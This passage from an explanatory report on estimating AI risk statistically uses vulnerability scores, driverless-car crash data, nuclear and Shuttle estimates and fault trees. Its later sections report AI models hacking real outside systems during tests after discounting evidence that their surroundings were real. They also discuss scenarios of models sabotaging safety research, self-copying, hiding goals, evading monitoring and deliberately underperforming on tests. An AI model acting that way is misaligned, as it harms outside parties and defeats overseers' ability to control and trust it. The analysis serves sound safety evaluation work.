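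Many companies instead use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to fix. FIRST compared the two by checking the scores of 139,473 flaws on October 1, 2023 against the attacks detected over the next 30 days. Sensors detected attempts to exploit 3,852 of the flaws.

| Rule for what to fix | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Exploited flaws missed |
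|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4.0%) | 686 |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65.2%) | 1,417 |

If a company picked flaws at random, 2.8% of them would be exploited, so the CVSS rule did only about 1.4 times as well as chance. With EPSS, the company would have had less than a twentieth of the work it had under the CVSS rule, but it would have missed about twice as many exploited flaws. It might want a lower EPSS threshold if it could make more repairs. These results are for the third version of EPSS, which FIRST replaced with a fourth in March 2025.

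The CVSS base score describes how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, warns that severity is not the same as risk, so the comparison doesn't show that CVSS is a bad measure of severity. A company needs to know both how severe a flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. A flaw that attackers will almost certainly try to use may be harmless on a computer with nothing valuable on it, and one that threatens a hospital's patient records may need urgent repair even if an attack is unlikely.

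EPSS also has a reporting problem. If attackers exploit a flaw in a way that no sensor detects, the training data records the flaw as unexploited. EPSS can therefore be very accurate at predicting detected attacks but less accurate at predicting attacks overall. Researchers can add sensors and see whether the results change, which is much easier than finding every person who received bad advice from a chatbot.

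### Why data work better here

EPSS and the web list can rely on data because of how people collect it. For the web list, testers run the same checks on many applications, so they find flaws without waiting for a victim to complain. They also know how many applications they tested, so they can turn a count into a rate. EPSS's developers see outcomes within a month, so they can correct the model's mistakes while its predictions still matter. For CWE, each vulnerability normally has its own identification number, which makes it harder to count the same flaw more than once.

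The incident data behind the language-model list have few of these advantages. OWASP knows how many records it collected, but not how many applications could have produced one or how many attacks went unnoticed during the year. Giving such data a quarter of the weight is a reasonable precaution, but using the same weight for every risk treats the data as equally informative about each. A statistical method could give the incident data more weight for risks that are better measured.

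OWASP could get much better data on prompt injection by copying the web list's method. If testers tried the same set of hidden instructions on 500 randomly chosen applications and 60 leaked test data, the failure rate would be 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 15%. Testers could repeat this every few months, adding new attacks but keeping some old ones for comparison. The result would not depend on whether a victim noticed an attack or on how an editor filed it.

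Similar tests could measure how often applications give wrong answers or let an agent delete files without permission. They would not measure how often criminals attack or how much a successful attack costs, so OWASP would still need company logs and loss records to rank the risks by expected harm. Some of the risks that most worried the Delphi panel, such as the concentration of power, can't be tested this way, because there is no large sample of separate societies in which to measure how often they occur.

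## How much can a record without catastrophes rule out?

The worst failures on most lists have no recorded incidents. That could mean these failures are practically impossible, or that people haven't yet used AI enough for them to happen. Statisticians can calculate how much use a clean record has to cover before it rules out a given failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has the same chance, p, on every use, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

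(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which James Hanley published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

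The bound is a worst case rather than a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as an estimate out of caution can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian method that includes prior knowledge.

Even so, the worst case can change a ranking. In the earlier example, a company's AI assistant handled ten million requests a year and deleted two customer databases, at $500,000 each. If it had deleted none, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be three deletions per ten million requests, or $1.5 million a year. Wrong answers cost the company $200,000 a year, so a year without deletions wouldn't prove that wrong answers were the bigger risk.

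For a catastrophe that affects the whole world, a year is a more natural trial than a request. The four years since ChatGPT's release have passed without an AI catastrophe, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 53%. The Delphi panel's highest estimate was 21.5% over five years, or about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, four years would pass without a catastrophe 82% of the time, and it would take about 62 years without one to reject the estimate with the same confidence. If the risk grows as AI improves, the early years are even weaker evidence.

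### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that every use carries the same risk, that the uses are independent and that someone would notice any failure. AI systems often violate all three assumptions. The table starts with ten million requests and no recorded deletions, then changes one assumption at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Effective number of trials | Deletions per 10 million requests that the record can't rule out |
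|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 10,000,000 | 3 |
| The current model handled only the last million requests | 1,000,000 | 30 |
| Users repeated the same 100,000 requests | 100,000 | 300 |
| Only 2% of deletions reach the record | 200,000 | 150 |

The requests an old model handled don't prove that a new model is safer, though it may be. Some of that evidence probably applies to the new model, but deciding how much takes judgment.

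If new customers mostly repeat what earlier customers asked, the added requests reveal little about how the model handles different ones. A model that handles a common request correctly a thousand times may still fail on an unusual one. More use also means more failures, even if the failure rate stays the same. If the rate is at the upper bound of three per ten million, a company that grows to 100 million requests a year should expect 30 deletions a year.

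Missed reports weaken the evidence from a clean record. If each failure is reported with probability r, the chance that a use produces a recorded failure is p × r, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × r). The bound rises further if the current model has handled few requests. If it handled only a million and the record includes 2% of deletions, the effective number of trials is 20,000, and the record can't rule out 1,500 deletions per ten million requests.

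### 275 million miles

Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems with good public data on both failures and use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

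| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Its rate is no higher (if it has no failures) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% (if it equals the human rate) | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower (if it is really 20% lower) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

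The requirements differ so much because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, however rare they are. At human rates, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths, but only 51 million to have 96 reported crashes.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million in the first calculation. That doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths, because the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas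 Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

Even one death would considerably increase the number of miles needed. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to show that its death rate was no higher than the human rate, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The death may not reflect how well the Waymo drove, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so a comparison of deaths on the same basis would have to include it.

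### What the same miles can show about injuries

Waymo's record is much more informative about less severe crashes. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes for the 271.3 million miles:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
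| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo had strong results on injuries long before it had driven enough miles to draw conclusions about serious ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, cites an earlier study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, enough to show statistically significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes (Waymo, 2026). Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 30% chance of none.

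Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion about the more common crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with the US government and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS notes that human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes. This probably makes the human record look better than it is, so Waymo's real advantage may be larger.

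The study could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Mileage can also help show whether a rising incident count comes from growing use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by the distance autonomous cars had driven in California. The count rose while the rate per mile fell, which suggests that growing use was behind the increase. This evidence is weak, because neither trend was statistically significant and the incidents came from several jurisdictions, not just California.

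Waymo's totals also combine all its software releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, puts Waymo's mileage through December 2025 at 170.7 million. Waymo therefore drove roughly 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, and any single release must have a shorter record still. This hardly matters for injury crashes, which are numerous and show a large reduction. For deaths, the current software's mileage could be too low to give even one expected death for comparison.

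### When one loss outweighs all the others

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a failure happens, but not on how bad it is. Some risks are heavy-tailed, which means that rare, enormous losses account for much of the expected harm.

In a hypothetical example, one type of AI failure costs companies $1 million in an ordinary year, and each year has a 2% chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is 0.98 × $1 million + 0.02 × $1 billion, or about $21 million a year. But there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and an analyst who averages those years will put the annual loss at $1 million. The average will probably stay that low for decades. If a disaster does come in the eleventh year, the average will jump to about $92 million, more than four times the expected loss.

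Disasters don't have to be a separate kind of event for this to happen. Suppose every incident costs at least $10,000, and the chance that one costs more than x dollars is:

(10,000/x)^1.1

Suppose the losses from AI incidents follow a power law, a common model for heavy-tailed losses, with a median of about $19,000 and an average of $110,000. About one incident in 25,000 would cost more than $100 million, but those incidents would account for 40% of the expected loss. A database of 1,800 incidents, roughly the size of the AI Incident Database, would have a 93% chance of containing none of them. Even if every incident were recorded perfectly, the average loss in the database would usually be below the true average.

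Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI follow this pattern. The exponent matters a lot because the average loss would be infinite at 1.0 or below. A few thousand ordinary incidents can't establish whether the same curve continues up to losses of billions. Losses may also have an upper limit, as the number of deaths in an ordinary car crash does.

A fault in a software update, however, could affect every car in a fleet on the same day, so miles are the wrong unit for that risk. If a company had released 100 updates without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of such a failure per update, however many miles the cars had driven. Similarly, a single flaw in a language model that thousands of companies use could make all their systems fail together, so their separate records provide less evidence about that risk than their number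 suggests.

### The accident triangle

When severe events are rare, one approach is to count minor ones and extrapolate. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

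The ratio of minor to serious accidents isn't fixed, so a company can't rely on it to estimate its chance of an AI disaster from help-desk tickets. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.7 million accident reports from 297 companies and got a different triangle, with ten minor injuries for each serious one. Minor and severe accidents don't always rise and fall together either, so fewer minor accidents may not mean a lower risk of severe ones. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that in the Finnish construction industry, years with more accidents tended to have fewer deaths. Some of this could be a reporting effect, since a firm that encourages workers to report small injuries will record more of them and may also be safer.

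The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, shows the danger of relying on the triangle. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low personal injury rate had given a misleading picture of how safely it handled dangerous chemicals. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, which have different causes.

Waymo's figures don't fit a fixed ratio either. Human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death, while Waymo had 61. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones instead of three. Three is too small a count to give a precise ratio, but even if the true expected number was close to nine, the top of the 95% interval, the ratio would be about 21.

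The ratio probably changed because Waymo avoids some types of crash much better than others. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than human drivers', while its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

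A thousand wrong answers about opening hours are very weak evidence of whether an AI assistant will delete a customer's database, but ten deletion attempts that its permissions blocked are much stronger evidence, because a successful deletion would start in the same way.

### Near misses as partial accidents

Precursor analysis builds on this difference. A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to a severe accident. An analyst asks what else would have had to go wrong for the accident to happen, instead of assuming a ratio between minor and major events.

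Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to estimate the chance that a failure at a nuclear plant would have led to reactor core damage. Analysts use a model of the plant that treats the failed equipment as failed and gives everything else its usual chance of failing. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten into the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining in one spot. The NRC put the added chance of core damage at about six in a thousand, although the event would not have appeared in a count of injuries.

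The same method works for an AI agent with access to customer databases. In this invented example, the company has three barriers against permanent data loss:

| Stage | Events in a year | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete a database without authorisation | 400 | |
| The permission check fails to stop it | 20 | 5% |
| The employee who approves deletions fails to stop it | 2 | 10% |
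| The backup fails and the data are lost | 0 | Unknown |

The company recorded no losses, and the rule of three puts the upper limit at three a year. But it also tested its backups 50 times, and one test failed. Based on that 2% failure rate, its best guess is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 losses a year, or one every 25 years.

That estimate assumes the backups fail independently of the other barriers. If an agent that gets past the first two can also reach the backups, and destroys them half the time, the expected number of losses is one a year. The 50 backup tests wouldn't reveal this unless an agent was trying to interfere with them. Precursor analysis can also miss an accident that happens in a way nobody has considered. Where there are no tests or logs for a barrier, analysts have to ask experts for the probability that it fails.

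Simulations can extend a record too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they covered only crashes that humans had, so they can't include a fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

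### The 2026 test incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

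Anthropic's four cases would add only about 0.2% to the AI Incident Database's total. These events matter much more as precursors, because they completed several steps on one path to a severe accident. The barrier between the test and the internet failed, the models carried on, and the outside systems' defences didn't keep them out. An analyst who had multiplied tiny probabilities for each step to get a negligible risk would have to raise at least some of those probabilities. Three companies reported such events, so a quirk of one company's models is a less likely cause, although the companies may have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests.

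How much the estimate should rise depends on how likely the remaining steps to catastrophe were. If an intrusion like these has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe before someone stops it, each one would count as a significant precursor by the NRC's standard for core damage. If the chance is one in ten million, it wouldn't count as a precursor at all. The disclosures don't show which figure is closer. The NRC has detailed models of reactors whose designs it knows, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI intrusion would spread through the world's computer networks.

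The incidents are also weak evidence about ordinary use. The companies were testing the models' ability to hack, so the models already had a reason to attack something, which a customer-service assistant normally doesn't have. Four cases without concealment also don't rule it out in general. By the exact form of the rule of three, they are compatible with a concealment rate as high as 53%, and the sample would omit any case in which a model successfully hid its actions.

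The most useful missing number is how often a model had the opportunity to intrude. Four intrusions in 1,000 tests would be a rate of 0.4%, and four in a million would be 0.0004%. Even those rates would mix failures of containment with the model's behavior, since a model in a properly sealed test can't reach an outside system whatever it tries to do. Companies could separate the two by publishing how many tests were accidentally connected to the internet and what the model did in each. Four intrusions in 40 such tests would be a failure rate of 10% once containment had failed, while four in four would be 100%.

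## Can experts estimate failures that have not happened yet?

When an incident record contains no catastrophes, people who understand how the system could fail have to estimate the probability of one. Nobody can check most of these estimates, but the Space Shuttle flew often enough to test a few.

### The Space Shuttle

After the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the disaster, he pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

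NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, there was a 39% chance of losing at least two. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million. This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after Challenger, when anyone would have been more pessimistic. But even counting only the 110 flights after Challenger, the chance of losing at least one shuttle was 67% at the engineers' estimate and about 0.1% at the managers'.

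The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin recalculated the risk of earlier flights using what the agency had since learned. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last. If every flight before Challenger had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance that all 24 would return safely was 8%. But the analysts had hindsight, so their figures don't show that anyone could have estimated 1 in 10 in 1981.

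Much of what the pessimists knew came from records. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew.

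Earlier Shuttle flights had also produced warnings. On several of them, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the rockets. In one case the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in a test, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion was a precursor of the failure that destroyed Challenger, but officials had treated each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

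It would be too simple to conclude that engineers are right and managers are wrong. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimated chance per flight | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
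| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The engines never destroyed a shuttle, so the record fits the first three estimates and doesn't clearly refute the fourth. Job titles alone wouldn't have explained the disagreement at NASA, since the two groups of engineers differed by a factor of 33. Rocketdyne's staff presumably knew the engine best, but their employer also sold it. A survey that averaged all four answers as "expert" estimates would report about 1 in 220, but none of the sources believed that figure, and most of it would come from one consultant. Anyone running a panel on AI risk should therefore record what each expert has worked on and who employs them, and show their answers separately.

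### Building a probability from steps

An analyst can divide the path to a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of asking for the chance of the disaster directly. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. If several things have to fail together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several rare causes would be enough, the analyst roughly adds them.

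Suppose a bank's AI agent pays invoices (all the numbers here are invented). Criminals send it 50 large forged invoices a year, and none has ever been paid. To succeed, a forgery has to get past three checks:

| Check | Share of all forgeries that it would miss |
|---|---|
| The AI agent compares the invoice with past orders | 10% |
| Fraud-detection software examines the payment | 5% |
| An employee approves it | 2% |

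If the checks fail independently, the bank should expect 50 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.005 losses a year, or one every 200 years.

But a very good forgery might fool all three. In the worst case, every forgery that would fool the employee would also fool the software, and every forgery that would fool the software would also fool the agent. The software would then miss half of the forgeries that the agent had accepted (5% out of 10%), and the employee would miss 40% of those that remained (2% out of 5%). The chance of getting past all three would be:

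0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02

The bank should then expect one loss a year, 200 times as many as before. Each check still misses the share shown in the table, so testing the checks separately would not reveal the problem. The bank would have to run the same forgeries through all three checks and see which got past more than one.

### Fifty years of reactor estimates

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, traces these methods to nuclear and aerospace engineering and singles out the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT finished for the NRC in 1975. The team analysed two American reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review committee led by physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but that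 the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima involved three reactors. Whether this refutes the estimate depends on how one counts:

| What counts | Number | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
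|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with a core melt, worldwide | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| Accidents, United States | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

The first row is less damning than it looks because the calculation treats the reactors as independent, when one tsunami cut off the power that cooled all three at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead of reactors avoids this error, but it leaves out the fact that several reactors on one site can fail together.

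Defenders of the estimate can reasonably add that the study covered American designs and that Chernobyl's reactor was very different. The American record alone, one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, is consistent with the study, but it would also be consistent with a risk several times higher. Critics could instead add accidents to the table, such as the one at Saint-Laurent in France, where some of a reactor's fuel melted in 1980. Whether it belongs there depends on how much fuel has to melt for an accident to count.

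Operators also fix the faults that an accident reveals, so past accidents are somewhat less representative of today's reactors. But an analyst who excludes every past accident for that reason will give any technology a perfect record. A fairer method would give old accidents less weight and allow for surprises like those that caused them.

On the most generous worldwide count, the observed rate is about three times the estimate. That would be a large error for an insurer, but it is small next to the Shuttle managers' error and much smaller than the disagreements about AI catastrophe, where domain experts and superforecasters differed eightfold on the chance of extinction. The reactor analysts had the advantage of being able to inspect a fixed design and test pumps and valves separately.

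### What people overlook when a branch is missing

A fault tree gives too low a total if it leaves out a cause. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people notice. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start, and asked what share of failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. They should have moved the missing causes' share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it:

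| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

Professional mechanics also failed to notice most of what was missing from the tree. The participants may have trusted whoever drew it to include the main causes. That is usually sensible, but it is a bad assumption for a new technology, because the people who draw the tree don't know all the main causes either.

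Feynman's own appendix has such a gap. He examined the Shuttle's rockets, engines and computers, and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the orbiter (the part that carried the crew) or the external fuel tank. In 2003, foam from Columbia's tank punched a hole in the orbiter's wing, so adding up the risks he examined would have left out the next accident.

The same thing can happen with any fixed list of AI risks. An expert who rates 24 categories, or a practitioner who votes on ten, cannot score a failure that isn't listed and probably won't notice that anything is missing. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking people to write down the risks they can think of before they see the list. They can also ask for the probability that the worst AI failure of the next five years will fit none of the categories. The experiment suggests that people will underestimate this probability,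 so organisers should treat the answer as a minimum.

### Step-by-step models of AI risk

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the main obstacle to using probabilistic risk assessment for AI is that the classical method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is doubtful for a language model that people use for almost anything. Such a model can also fail in ways that hide the error. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect. Its proposed framework has assessors search methodically for severe risks, including those from unprecedented abilities, because otherwise they tend to pick hazards that people already talk about.

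Cyberattacks are easier to start with because criminals already carry them out and security teams know the usual steps. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains one benefit of separating those steps. A model that helps with a step where attackers without AI almost always fail could raise the risk far more than one that helps with a step they already find easy.

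The most developed example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of different attacks. Each model starts with a baseline without AI, which includes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm from a successful attack. Experts then estimate how AI would change these values, given its score on tests of hacking ability. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to question the experts. To reduce overconfidence, they also say how confident they are in each range they give. For the number of attacks, they must consider both whether AI lets existing criminals attack more often and whether it attracts less skilled ones.

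With invented numbers, a simplified version of one model might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 14 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $56 million |

Together, these modest changes nearly triple the expected loss. The real models divide success into the stages of an attack and link the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the result.

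In the nine models, AI makes attacks more effective, speeds them up and widens the choice of targets, but the main source of the increase in risk differs from one scenario to another. Knowing that source is probably more useful to a security team than knowing the total increase. The team needs defences that work at scale if the increase comes from more attempts, but can strengthen its defences against a single stage of the attack if the increase comes from there.

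The totals are less reliable because multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four values could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about four. If experts who overestimate one value overestimate them all, it could be wrong by a factor of 16. The researchers also used language models in place of human experts. This makes it easier to fill in a large risk model, but agreement between language models and experts only weakly confirms the estimates, since the language models learned from much of the same literature that the experts read.

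The link from test scores to harm may be the weakest part. The biology studies showed that a high test score doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Cybench, one of the hacking tests, can measure little further progress because AI already solves most of its tasks. Still, researchers can compare the baseline with recorded losses and replace a guess about one stage with an experimental result. They can't correct a direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe in these ways.

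### Reviewing a claim that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks down a catastrophe that has not happened. In its main scenario, a misaligned model uses its access to an organisation's systems to sabotage safety research, copy itself elsewhere or do something similar. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considers three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

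Anthropic's approach looks like probabilistic risk assessment, but it describes the results in words such as "very unlikely" and "low". These are harder to test than a number. The Shuttle managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure was precise enough for others to show that it was wrong.

Anthropic lists eight paths to catastrophe and argues that they cover the risk sufficiently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the list useful but rejects that conclusion. He argues that a company's success with eight dangers it prepared for shows little about how it would handle an unexpected one. Adding a ninth path would not by itself solve this missing-branch problem.

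Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that affects a model's behaviour broadly. Such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably be failing too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it exists and a 20% chance that safeguards fail. The chance of both is 1% if these are independent, but close to 5% if a model that can hide its goals can also evade monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models were better at covert behaviour than it believes.

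He says Anthropic recently failed to notice something much less subtle. By his account, models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. That is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but nobody was watching for these intrusions when they happened, which weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed other misbehaviour.

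METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

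Capability was the easiest part to support, which makes sense because an accident that requires several steps is unlikely if the model can't perform one of them, whatever its goals are. Reviewers can test this by giving the model the difficult step, although it might deliberately do badly. There is no comparable test for whether a model has hidden goals. An argument from limited ability also stops holding as models improve. METR's conclusion covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026, so it doesn't contradict the Delphi panel's much more worrying estimates for the period to 2030.

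In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) also judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. Anthropic had claimed in February that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The claim relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field, suggested that the model couldn't do so.

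By November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but now thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had much better access this time. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR weighed the evidence to reach its judgment, much as someone reading an expert's survey answer can't check the reasoning behind it.

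Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Feynman's appendix shows the value of this, because he published the failure counts, engine hours and conflicting estimates alongside his own opinion, and anyone can still use them to check whether he was right.

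## How can expert estimates and incident counts be combined by formula?

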